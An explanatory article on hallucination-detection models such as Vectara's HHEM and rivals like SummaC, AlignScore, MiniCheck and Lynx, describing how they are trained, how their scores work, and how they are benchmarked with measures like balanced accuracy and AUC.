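# Hallucination-evaluation models such as Vectara's HHEM, and how well they work beyond summarisation

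## What question does a hallucination-evaluation model answer?

A hallucination-evaluation model estimates how well one text supports another. The first text is the source, such as a news article or a handful of search results, and the second is a response that a language model wrote and that should rely on the source, such as a summary of the article. The best known of these models is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which the company Vectara released in November 2023. Software developers use HHEM and similar models to check what their chatbots and search assistants write. Vectara also uses HHEM to rank language models by how often their summaries make claims the article doesn't support.

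People use "hallucination" to mean almost any false output from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings. A statement is non-factual if knowledge about the world does not support it, and unfaithful if it departs from the text the model had to work from. HHEM tests only for unfaithfulness, so for HHEM a hallucination is any content in the response that the source does not support, even if that content is true.

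### Support and truth come apart

Vectara's model card (documentation page) for HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version from 2024, includes an example in which the source is "The capital of France is Berlin" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris". The response is true, but HHEM gives it 0.011 on a scale from 0 (no support from the source) to 1 (full support). The low score is correct because the source doesn't support the response. A response that repeated the mistake about Berlin would be fully supported, even though it would be false.

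One reason to build a checker that can mark down a true sentence is that nobody can check an open-ended chatbot against everything that is true. Simon Hughes, who ran the project at Vectara, pointed out in DT Next's *Beware*, a news story about the launch, that this would mean going through all the information there is. Checking a summary against one article is a much smaller job, and two careful people can usually do it and compare their results.

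The rest of the explanation is how businesses use LLMs. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website wants answers from its own documents, not from the model's memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine first fetches documents relevant to the user's question, and the LLM then writes an answer from them. Vectara's launch post, *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2023), describes this as a move from closed-book to open-book question answering. If the firm's refund policy allows 30 days, the answer has to say 30 days, whatever the LLM learned about refunds elsewhere. Text that should say only what a given source supports is called grounded output.

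A response can be faithful to its source and still be wrong or unhelpful. If the search engine fetches an outdated refund policy and the LLM repeats it accurately, the customer gets a wrong answer that even a perfect detector would pass. HHEM also takes only the source and the response, with no separate input for the user's question, so a response can score highly even if it omits the important part or answers a different question.

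### The relation runs one way

HHEM scores how well the first text supports the second, so their order matters. It gives "I am in California" followed by "I am in United States" a score of 0.647. Swapping the sentences lowers the score to 0.129, since a person in the United States may not be in California. Code that calls the model therefore has to put the source first, as Vectara stressed in the model card for HHEM-1.0, the original version.

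Direction also distinguishes this task from measuring how similar two texts are. In one of the articles Vectara used at launch, the actor Mark Wahlberg was a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, and an LLM's summary made Pacquiao a fan of Wahlberg. Because the words hardly change, a count of shared words would rate the summary very highly, but HHEM-2.1-Open gives a one-sentence version of the reversal a score of 0.054.

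In the California pair, the source never mentions that California is in the United States. The reader has to know that, so a source can support a response without containing every fact in it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which supplied much of the field's vocabulary, does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. The California inference is uncontroversial, but there is no sharp point at which an inference that relies on outside knowledge becomes an addition, and this causes some of the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination.

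### Contradictions and unsupported additions

Some bad responses contradict the source. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM v2* (2024), the source reports goldfish of up to 2kg and koi carp of up to 8kg and a metre long, but the response describes goldfish of up to 8kg and a metre long. Other bad responses add information that isn't in the source. Vectara's launch post quotes a short police report about plants in "an elaborate grow house", which Google's PaLM model summarised as cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Cannabis is a fair guess, but nothing in the report supports the £100,000 figure.

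Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later used the terms differently, with "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for both contradictions of the input and additions to it. "Contradiction" and "unsupported addition" are clumsier terms but less likely to be misunderstood.

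Researchers disagree about whether unsupported additions do any harm. One of the systems in the 2020 study summarised a BBC article about the London mayoral race and correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not give. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions like that. They also found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, though the systems that wrote those summaries are now very old. Bao and colleagues label an unsupported addition "benign" if it is true or reasonable, so that a reader may accept it. They also use the label "questionable" for cases where people differ over whether there is a hallucination at all. HHEM has neither label, and by its definition a helpful date and an invented street value should both get low scores.

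### From inference to a score

HHEM builds on an older task, natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Vectara uses the same terms, calling the source the premise and the response the hypothesis. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 pairs of sentences by showing people the caption of a photograph and asking them to write new captions. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" follows from this caption, which is called entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might or might not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the caption.

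A detector treats entailment as support and the other two labels, contradiction and neutral, as failures. HHEM puts both failures at the low end of a single scale, so a user who sees 0.05 cannot tell whether the response contradicted the source or added to it, or where. But merging the labels avoids a problem that Bowman and colleagues discuss. If one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and another describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic, they contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. A detector doesn't have to distinguish these cases, because the source doesn't support the response in either.

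Turning the score into a verdict requires a threshold, usually 0.5. On its public leaderboard, Vectara counts any summary scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists HHEM with the same threshold. A developer who is more worried about invented content than false alarms can set it higher.

A score of 0.647 means a 65% chance that the response is supported only if the developers have calibrated the score. Calibrating means adjusting the scores until about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 are supported, and likewise along the rest of the scale. Vectara explains in the post on HHEM v2 that raw scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, and that it calibrated that version, which it sells as a service. The California pair is a reason for caution, because the inference is about as safe as an inference can be, but its score is only a little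 above the threshold.

Length causes a different problem. A summary may contain nine sound statements and one invented figure, and a single score has to cover all ten. The common remedy is claim splitting, which means breaking the response into single statements and checking each one separately against the source. This requires another program to do the splitting. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3, an LLM with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), compared with about 0.1 billion in HHEM-2.1-Open.

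### Small classifiers and LLM judges

Any automatic system that labels responses as supported or hallucinated is a detector, and there are two main kinds. HHEM is a small classifier. Such models are trained for this one job, usually have 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, and output only a score or a label. The alternative is an LLM judge, a general-purpose LLM that receives the source, the response and an instruction to decide whether the source supports the response. In *HHEM 2.1* (2024), Vectara argues that judges are slow and expensive, and that an LLM judging the work of a similar LLM may miss the same errors. It timed HHEM-2.1 at 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card for a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a claim-splitting method built on GPT-4 could take 35 seconds. Vectara sells the faster product, and this comparison doesn't measure accuracy. Tamber and colleagues,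 several of them from Vectara, found that the largest LLMs usually made the best detectors. They averaged results over four sets of summaries, using a measure where guessing scores 50% and having each detector read each summary whole. GPT-4o, now long out of date, reached 77% with its best prompt, and HHEM-2.1-Open reached 66%.

Small detectors spread anyway because they are easy to obtain and inexpensive to run. Vectara published Hughes's launch post for HHEM on 6 November 2023. He died that month, and the model is named in his honour, according to Vectara's 2024 guide for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone could download HHEM for free and use it commercially. The repository for the current open version, Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, takes up 439 MB, and the model runs on an ordinary desktop processor. Users don't have to send confidential documents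 to an outside company or pay by the query. One developer of a competing small classifier, Metry630, puts the price of a Claude Opus judge at about $12.73 per 1,000 checks, which is little for a test but adds up for a service that checks every answer it gives. By the time Tamber and colleagues wrote in 2025, people had downloaded HHEM more than 3.5 million times.

### How to tell whether a detector is any good

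Researchers test a detector on responses that people have already labelled. Suppose readers have checked 1,000 summaries and found hallucinations in 200. That share, 20%, is the base rate. A detector then sorts the same summaries as follows.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 64 | 136 | 200 |
| Supported | 24 | 776 | 800 |

Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags, here 64 of 200, or 32%. Specificity is the share of supported responses that it passes, here 776 of 800, or 97%. Vectara's own figures imply rates close to these for HHEM-2.1-Open on the summaries in RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled LLM responses.

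Plain accuracy makes the detector look better than it is because most of the summaries are supported. The detector classifies 840 of the 1,000 summaries correctly (64 hallucinated and 776 supported), which is 84%, but a program that answered "supported" every time would score 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, corrects for this imbalance. On that measure the detector scores 64.5% and the program scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. Because there are four supported summaries for every hallucinated one, a missed hallucination lowers balanced accuracy as much as four false alarms. Whether that weighting is right depends on who is using the detector and for what.

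Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated. Here it is 64 of 88, or 73%. Precision changes with the base rate, even if the detector doesn't change. If only 50 of the 1,000 summaries contained hallucinations, the detector would catch 16 of them at the same recall and specificity and raise 28 or 29 false alarms, so precision would fall to 36%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, twice their product divided by their sum, which is low if either of them is low. In the example with 200 hallucinations, it is 44%. Many papers instead report macro F1, which is the average of this figure and the F1 calculated with supported responses as the target. The second F1 is 91% here, so macro F1 is 68%. The same detector's performance on the same summaries can therefore be reported as an F1 of 44% or 68%. The target class also varies between papers, and in some, "recall"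 means the share of supported responses that the detector recognises.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks responses, so it can be high even when the cut-off is badly placed. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen supported response scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and one that ranks every supported response above every hallucinated one gets 100%. The card for HHEM-2.1-Open has seven demonstration pairs. On a plain reading, the source supports the response in two of them, which score 0.647 and 0.897, and doesn't in the other five, which score between 0.005 and 0.185, so the AUC is 100%. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 misclassifies the California pair, which scores 0.647,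 and lowers balanced accuracy from 100% to 75%, but the AUC does not change.

Recall and specificity do not depend on the base rate, but they do depend on the kind of text. If a detector trained on short news summaries is given a long contract, or an answer that combines material from five web pages, it may miss errors that it would have caught in news. Transfer is how well a detector keeps its accuracy on text unlike its training data.

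## What are HHEM and similar detectors trained on?

Labelled hallucinations are scarce because the labeller has to read the source as well as the response. According to *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a typical dataset contains at most about 2,000 human-labelled summaries, which is not much for training a detector. Developers have therefore borrowed examples from related tasks or generated hallucinations with software. Either way, the detector learns from errors that may differ from the ones LLMs make.

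### HHEM-1.0

The original HHEM is a version of DeBERTa-v3-base, a Microsoft language model with 184 million parameters that processes text but doesn't generate it. Vectara set it up as a cross-encoder, which takes the source and the response together as one sequence, so the model can relate every word of the response to every word of the source. A design that needs less compute would turn each text into a list of numbers separately and compare the two lists, but this easily loses details such as who was a fan of whom. HHEM-1.0 produces a single number x, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. An x of 0 gives 0.5, the usual threshold.

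The source and the response together must fit within 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words of English. A longer article has to be cut, and any claim that depends on the missing part will then look unsupported.

Vectara trained the model on NLI data first. This included SNLI, the photo-caption pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected, and MultiNLI, which has similar pairs drawn from fiction, speech and other kinds of text. Vectara then continued the training on three more datasets:

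- **FEVER** is a fact-checking dataset. People wrote short claims based on Wikipedia sentences, often changing a detail, and other people decided whether Wikipedia supported the claim, refuted it or didn't settle the matter.
- **VitaminC** is built around edits to Wikipedia. Suppose an editor raises a film's takings from $50 million to $60 million. The claim that the film took more than $55 million fits the new sentence but not the old one, so the dataset has two nearly identical sources with opposite labels.
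- **PAWS** has pairs of sentences that share almost all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The label records whether one sentence is a paraphrase of the other.

Vectara's model card describes these as "summarization datasets", but none of them consists of summaries written by language models. The responses are mostly single sentences. A model can learn from this data to catch a contradiction, a changed figure or a swap of names. For example, HHEM-1.0 gives a score near 0 to "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" when the source says that Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny, and PAWS contains this kind of error.

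PAWS also fits the task imperfectly, because a paraphrase requires two sentences to support each other, while the task only requires the source to support the response. A response that leaves out half of the source can therefore be fully supported without being a paraphrase. The NLI data has a different weakness because caption writers draw fairly loose conclusions. Vectara gives a similar pair as a positive example, with "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" as the source and "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" as the response. HHEM-1.0 scores it at 0.61, although the drink may not have been alcoholic and the man may not have drunk it yet.

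The most serious gap is the long response that is mostly right. Vectara's post on HHEM-2.1 gives an example in which the source is a short description of the film *Boyhood*, covering its plot and when it was shot. The summary repeats the plot almost word for word but adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor, although the source names no director or writer. HHEM-1.0 scores this summary 0.9788, close to full support, while HHEM-2.1 scores it 0.2576.

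Linklater directed *Boyhood* and Taylor didn't co-write it, but the source text supports neither addition. HHEM-1.0 probably made this mistake because few of its training examples put an invented detail next to a long stretch of faithful copying, so the copying dominated the score. This is only one example, though, and the company selling the newer model chose it.

### HHEM-2.0 to HHEM-2.3

Vectara announced HHEM-2.0 in April 2024 as a commercial model for English, French and German. It removed the 512-token limit. Vectara disclosed little about the training data except that it didn't include RAGTruth or any text generated by other LLMs. The company described this as a handicap in comparisons with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because those models had generated about a third of RAGTruth and might be better at judging their own text.

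Vectara did use RAGTruth's summaries to calibrate the model's scores, along with the test portion of AggreFact, an older collection of labelled summaries. It then reported the model's accuracy on the same two collections. Calibration changes which responses score below 0.5, so these results don't show how the model performs on entirely new data.

HHEM-2.1 followed later in 2024, in a commercial version and a free one, HHEM-2.1-Open. Vectara had changed its training policy by then. Tamber and colleagues report that Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open on RAGTruth's training set "among other datasets" and that the remaining details are confidential. The open model was therefore trained partly on real LLM responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. Its recall on RAGTruth's summaries is about 32%, compared with 11% for HHEM-2.0. Some of that gain may come from training on data from the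 same dataset, but nobody outside Vectara can tell how much without the rest of the training data.

| Version | Access | Base model | What Vectara has disclosed about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 (2023) | Free | DeBERTa-v3-base, 184 million parameters | NLI data, then FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS |
| HHEM-2.0 (2024) | Commercial | Undisclosed | No RAGTruth and no text from other LLMs |
| HHEM-2.1 (2024) | Commercial | Undisclosed | Nothing specific |
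| HHEM-2.1-Open (2024) | Free | FLAN-T5-base, 110 million parameters | RAGTruth's training set and other, confidential data |
| HHEM-2.3 | Commercial | Undisclosed | Nothing specific |

Unlike HHEM-1.0, HHEM-2.1-Open is built on FLAN-T5-base, a small Google model trained to follow written instructions, and Vectara phrases the task as an instruction. Every input starts with a padding token, a placeholder normally used to fill unused space. The question "Determine if the hypothesis is true given the premise?" follows, then the source, labelled "Premise", and the response, labelled "Hypothesis". Vectara's prediction function adds this template automatically, but developers who run the model through other software have to add it themselves.

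Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a converted copy of the model, documents how the score is produced. HHEM uses only FLAN-T5's encoder, the half that reads text, with an extra layer that outputs two numbers for every token. The software uses only the pair at the first position, which holds a placeholder. The placeholder has no meaning of its own, but the encoder passes information between all positions, so the model can learn during training to gather the information for the score there.

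If h is the number for hallucinated and c is the number for consistent, the score is e^c / (e^h + e^c), which depends only on the difference between them. In the California example, which scores 0.647, c is larger than h by only about 0.6. In another of Vectara's pairs, where a man drinking from a fountain becomes a man reading a book, h is larger by 5.3 and the score is 0.005.

Vectara lists 11 languages for HHEM-2.3, its current commercial model: English, German, French, Portuguese, Spanish, Arabic, simplified Chinese, Korean, Russian, Japanese and Hindi. Vectara's public leaderboard uses the commercial model, according to its *Hallucination Detection*, while most outside research has tested the open one. A researcher who finds a weakness in HHEM-2.1-Open therefore can't be sure that the leaderboard's model shares it, and can't download HHEM-2.3 to test it.

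### SummaC compares sentences

Other developers have published more about their methods. SummaC, from 2021, needs hardly any new training because it takes an existing NLI model and changes how that model processes a summary. Laban and colleagues noticed that NLI models were trained on pairs of single sentences and did badly on whole documents. In one of their examples, the article did not support the third sentence of a summary, yet an NLI model given both texts whole assigned a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary.

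SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every possible pair. The article in the example has four sentences and the summary has three, which makes 12 pairs. These are the entailment scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
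| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each column (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04), on the reasoning that one supporting sentence is enough. It then averages these to give the summary a score of 0.67. Without the sentence that scored 0.04, the summary would score 0.985.

The highest score in a column may be a fluke, so a second version uses the whole column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns these counts into one number per sentence. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 examples from FactCC, an earlier project that used rule-based software to make false summaries by negating true sentences or swapping their names, pronouns or numbers. Because the layer has so few parameters, it learns little beyond how to weigh the NLI model's scores, and it can't detect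 errors that the NLI model doesn't recognise.

SummaC is good at finding a summary sentence that resembles nothing in the article. It has more trouble when the evidence is spread across several sentences. If one sentence gives a stadium's old capacity and another says that a renovation doubled it, neither sentence alone supports the new figure. Splitting the source into sentences can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a later detector, tested SummaC with sources divided into paragraphs instead of sentences, and this improved its results.

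Averaging can also hide unsupported sentences. The summary in the example scores 0.67, above the common 0.5 threshold, even though a third of it has no support. A ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89.

### AlignScore borrows from seven tasks

AlignScore, from 2023, also compares pieces of text, but trains a new model to do so. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it was trained. The data comes from more than 30 datasets covering seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. Each dataset contributes up to 500,000 examples, for a total of 4.7 million. Every example was converted into a source, a claim and a label, then used to train RoBERTa, a reading model similar to DeBERTa.

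Some of the conversions produce mislabelled examples. Each example in a question-answering dataset has a passage, a question and the right answer, so another model rewrites the question and answer as a statement that the passage supports. The dataset has no wrong answers to turn into unsupported statements, so AlignScore hid the right answer in the passage and had a language model guess what was missing. Wang and colleagues found that many of the guesses were the same as the right answer or close to it. Those examples taught the detector to reject supported statements.

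The similarity data is also an odd fit, because two sentences can be similar without either supporting the other, as in the Wahlberg reversal. When Wang and colleagues turned this data into labels for their version of AlignScore, they counted a similarity of 0.45 out of 1 as support.

AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the response into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. The chunks let it check claims that draw on several neighbouring source sentences, which SummaC can't do because it compares single sentences in pairs. AlignScore still can't combine evidence from two distant chunks, and the average can hide an unsupported sentence.

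AlignScore's varied training data covers many ways in which a text can support a claim, but it includes fewer small errors in names and numbers. Wang and colleagues tested AlignScore on a source that says Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise. It gave 0.965 to a claim that spelled her name "Mari Louze". Another source gave the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft". The claim scored 0.98 with the figure written as "2,000" and 0.02 with it written as "2000".

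Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with less data. They removed the suspicious wrong answers and four of the datasets, and kept at most 20,000 examples from each of the others. Then they had an LLM, Mistral-7B, alter names and numbers in supported claims. Some edits only reworded a number ("100" to "one hundred") while others changed its value ("100" to "101"), so the detector had to learn the difference. The resulting model, LIM-RA, was trained on about 490,000 examples. It scores "Mari Louze" at 0.44 and the figure without a comma at 0.86. It also beat AlignScore on average across 33 test datasets, so most of the 4.7 million examples were probably unnecessary.

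### TrueTeacher learns from real summaries

FactCC's rules can produce only errors that a programmer thought of. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) instead used errors that summarisation models had made on their own. They trained five sizes of T5, a Google language model, to write summaries in the style of XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and then used these models to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a much larger LLM with 540 billion parameters, labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This produced about 1.4 million examples without human labelling.

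Using summarisation models of five sizes gave a range of errors. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest model's. The detector trained on these labels, also called TrueTeacher, is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. That is large for a specialised detector, but about a fiftieth the size of FLAN-PaLM.

The method trains a detector on the errors that summarisation models of that period made, in roughly the proportions in which they made them. It can't teach the detector to recognise errors that FLAN-PaLM missed, because those summaries were labelled as consistent. Gekhman and colleagues tried filtering out doubtful labels by having FLAN-PaLM check its own work. This made the labels more accurate but did not improve the detector trained on them.

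The TrueTeacher paper also compared training data directly, using the same T5 model and 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN and Daily Mail articles. On summaries of BBC articles, the model trained on FactCC's rule-made errors had an AUC of 65%, and the one trained on TrueTeacher's examples had 86%. A model trained only on ANLI, a set of difficult NLI examples that contains no summaries, reached 85%. So when the test articles came from a different source, training on the rule-made errors was worse than training on no summaries at all, while training on TrueTeacher's examples was about as good.

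The comparison favours TrueTeacher, since it was trained on summaries in the BBC style, even though the articles were not from the BBC. The bigger limitation is that those summaries came from T5, an older model whose output is short and often clumsy. A detector trained on them has had no examples like the fluent mistakes of a current LLM.

### MiniCheck removes a fact from the source

MiniCheck instead creates training examples by keeping the claim fixed and changing the source. The aim is to train a detector that checks every fact in a sentence and can combine evidence from several places. One example starts with the claim, taken from Wikipedia, that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000.

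GPT-3.5 splits this sentence into two facts, one about the 5,000 people and one about the capacity. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. The capacity of 3,000, for example, follows from a statement that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and another that a renovation doubled this. GPT-4 then writes a short news article that includes all four sentences but doesn't state either fact, so a reader has to do the multiplication to confirm the capacity.

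To get unsupported examples, GPT-4 writes the article again with one of the four sentences missing. The claim remains the same, and so do its two parts, but the labels change:

| The article | Over 5,000 people were staying there | The stadium holds 3,000 | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all the evidence | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Omits the renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
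| Omits the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Omits the identity and size of the group in the stadium | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

To label these examples correctly, a detector has to identify when the article is missing one fact needed to support the claim. It can't rely on the claim's plausibility, because the same claim appears with both labels, or on overlapping words, because all four articles are about people camping in the Tijuana Stadium.

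Removing a sentence from an article does not always leave the claim unsupported, because the remaining sentences may still support it. The developers therefore used GPT-4 to check each shortened article, and discarded the 53% that still supported the claim.

Articles written by GPT-4 are not much like real ones, so the developers made half of the synthetic data with a second procedure, which starts with about 300 real news articles. They cut each article into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. Software then deleted each part's sentences one at a time, and after every deletion GPT-4 judged whether the remaining text still supported each fact in the summary. GPT-4 also compared the summary with the article's other two parts, which might support some of it in different words.

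The two procedures gave about 7,000 examples each. For most versions of MiniCheck, the developers added 21,000 examples from ANLI that earlier NLI models had misclassified. The total of 35,000 is less than 1% of the number used to train AlignScore. The best model in the paper was a version of FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters, about seven times as large as HHEM-2.1-Open.

Three of the researchers checked the labels on 80 synthetic examples and found that about 80% were right, while a single human labeller was right 85% to 88% of the time. Many of the disputed cases depended on how much a reader may assume. In one example, the claim was that a woman had married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the article mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

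MiniCheck also tests a simpler way of making training data, which is just to ask GPT-4 to insert errors into its summary sentences. A detector trained on this data did worse than chance on examples with evidence spread over several sentences. These were MiniCheck's own examples, which favours its method, but a result below chance suggests that the detector had learned the wrong pattern from the inserted errors.

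MiniCheck's training deals mainly with missing support, which is the problem in the *Boyhood* summary. It is less useful for the odd mistakes LLMs make when they write, because nearly all its claims are accurate sentences from Wikipedia or accurate summaries by GPT-4. The training data is all in English. The detector also assumes that one document, or one chunk of a long document, is enough to support a claim, so a figure that depends on pages 2 and 40 of a report may look unsupported. As with HHEM, the output doesn't show which part of the claim failed.

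A later version with 7 billion parameters was still among the best small detectors in late 2025. In *HalluGuard*'s comparison (2025), it averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy over 11 datasets. That was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, and slightly ahead of Granite Guardian 3.3, a detector with 8 billion parameters.

### Lynx and HAD explain their verdicts

Lynx, which Patronus AI released in 2024, is closer to an LLM judge. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (*Lynx*, 2024) trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on only 2,400 examples. Unlike HHEM, Lynx receives the user's question as well as the source and the answer. It writes its reasoning as bullet points before giving a verdict of "PASS" or "FAIL".

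Lynx's training examples came in equal numbers from four datasets: RAGTruth, DROP (questions that require reasoning about a paragraph), CovidQA and PubMedQA. For half of them, GPT-4o changed the correct answer just enough to make it inconsistent with the source. GPT-4o also wrote the reasoning that Lynx was trained to imitate.

The difference can be small, as in one example from DROP. The source describes an American football game in which a Kansas City player kicked a 42-yard field goal and a Rams player kicked a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the altered answer is "Rams". The detector has to find both kicks, work out who played for whom, and compare the distances, which is more steps than anything in FEVER or PAWS requires.

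This trains Lynx on short answers that are wrong in one respect. Apart from the RAGTruth examples, Lynx gets less practice with long answers that are right except for an added detail. Ravi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's alterations to build much of HaluBench, the benchmark they tested Lynx on, so being good at spotting the way GPT-4o inserts errors raises a detector's score.

It is also unclear whether Lynx was trained on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts. The Lynx paper mentions FinanceBench in its introduction but not in its training section. As a precaution, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) left out Lynx's results on FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA. According to its *Lynx* page, Patronus AI no longer offers Lynx as a product, though the research is still public.

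*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues defined 11 types of hallucination and had GPT-4o insert them into many kinds of correct output, including summaries, poems, dialogue and maths solutions. GPT-4o then checked the altered outputs, and 82% passed. The final training set has about 90,000 examples, with two hallucinated outputs for every correct one. Xu and colleagues used it to train the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese LLM. The trained models name the type of error, quote the words at fault and write a correction.

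HAD defines hallucination more broadly than HHEM does, including omissions of important information, self-contradictions, failures to follow instructions and factual errors about the world. Detecting factual errors requires background knowledge, which small models have little of. The 14-billion-parameter version often classified factual errors as correct, with F1 scores of 36% and 27% on the two types that depend most on background knowledge. The broader definition can also be unhelpful for grounded output, because a user who wants to know whether the source supports a summary might see it flagged for its length instead.

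### Detectors of 2026

Several newer detectors label each token of the response instead of giving the whole response one score, so a user can see which words the source doesn't support. LettuceDetect, for example, was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the individual words that were hallucinated. For the *Boyhood* summary, the ideal output would highlight the names of the director and the writers and leave the plot unmarked.

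*Fast and Faithful* (2026) applies the same idea to long documents. Its detector reads everything the search engine fetched, in a single pass, because the evidence for a claim may be anywhere in it. The paper also warns that if almost every example in a dataset contains a hallucination, as in some synthetic sets, the detector learns to flag too much. It recommends using data that resembles real RAG output in both style and error rate. By that standard, HAD's mix, in which two-thirds of the examples are hallucinated, looks risky for a service whose answers are usually right, though Xu and colleagues chose it for a model that had to learn 11 types of error.

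*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which returns to splitting the text. It breaks the response into single claims, and a small entailment model compares each claim with pieces of the source in several sizes. The varying sizes help with evidence that SummaC misses when it looks at one sentence at a time. HallDetect also drops the simple average and flags the whole response if the source clearly contradicts even one claim. This suits contradictions better than additions, because a response that invents a director doesn't contradict a source that names none.

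*Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to use fewer labels, starting with about 2% of a set of 16,700 labelled examples, or a little over 300. Software translates the texts into French, Spanish or Chinese and back again, which changes the wording but should preserve the meaning. Pairing up the results gives about 7,000 training pairs. A DeBERTa model then learns to give the same verdict however the text is phrased, which AlignScore failed to do when a comma disappeared. But 300 examples contain a limited range of errors, and paraphrasing them doesn't add new kinds. Translation may also blur small differences that a detector should notice, such as between "may" and "will".

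These methods are hard to rank. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not rank its own detector against LettuceDetect and MiniCheck, because the three differ in training data, test conditions and metrics. HHEM-2.1-Open, Lynx and LettuceDetect were trained on RAGTruth's training set, but MiniCheck was not, so a comparison on RAGTruth's test set partly measures which detectors were trained on similar examples.

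## How are these detectors validated, and how good are the labels?

Developers validate a detector by running it on responses that people have labelled and counting how often it agrees with the labels. The score therefore depends on which responses they chose, how they counted agreement and whether the labels are right.

### The main test sets

Six collections supply many of the scores that developers publish for HHEM and its competitors.

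| Test set | What the detector judges | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them, and how finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | Summaries, dialogue replies, claims and paraphrases | Mostly older language models, and people for some of the claims | Labels from 11 existing datasets, reduced to yes or no for each text |
| SummaC | News summaries | Summarisation models older than ChatGPT | Mostly crowd workers; one label per summary |
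| AggreFact-SOTA | News summaries | T5, BART and PEGASUS | Labels from earlier datasets; one per summary |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and descriptions of structured data | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 | Human annotators; individual words |
| TofuEval | Summaries of interviews and council meetings | Six LLMs, including GPT-3.5 | Linguists; each sentence |
| LLM-AggreFact | Mostly single sentences | Mostly LLMs and AI search engines | Labels from ten datasets; mostly one per sentence |

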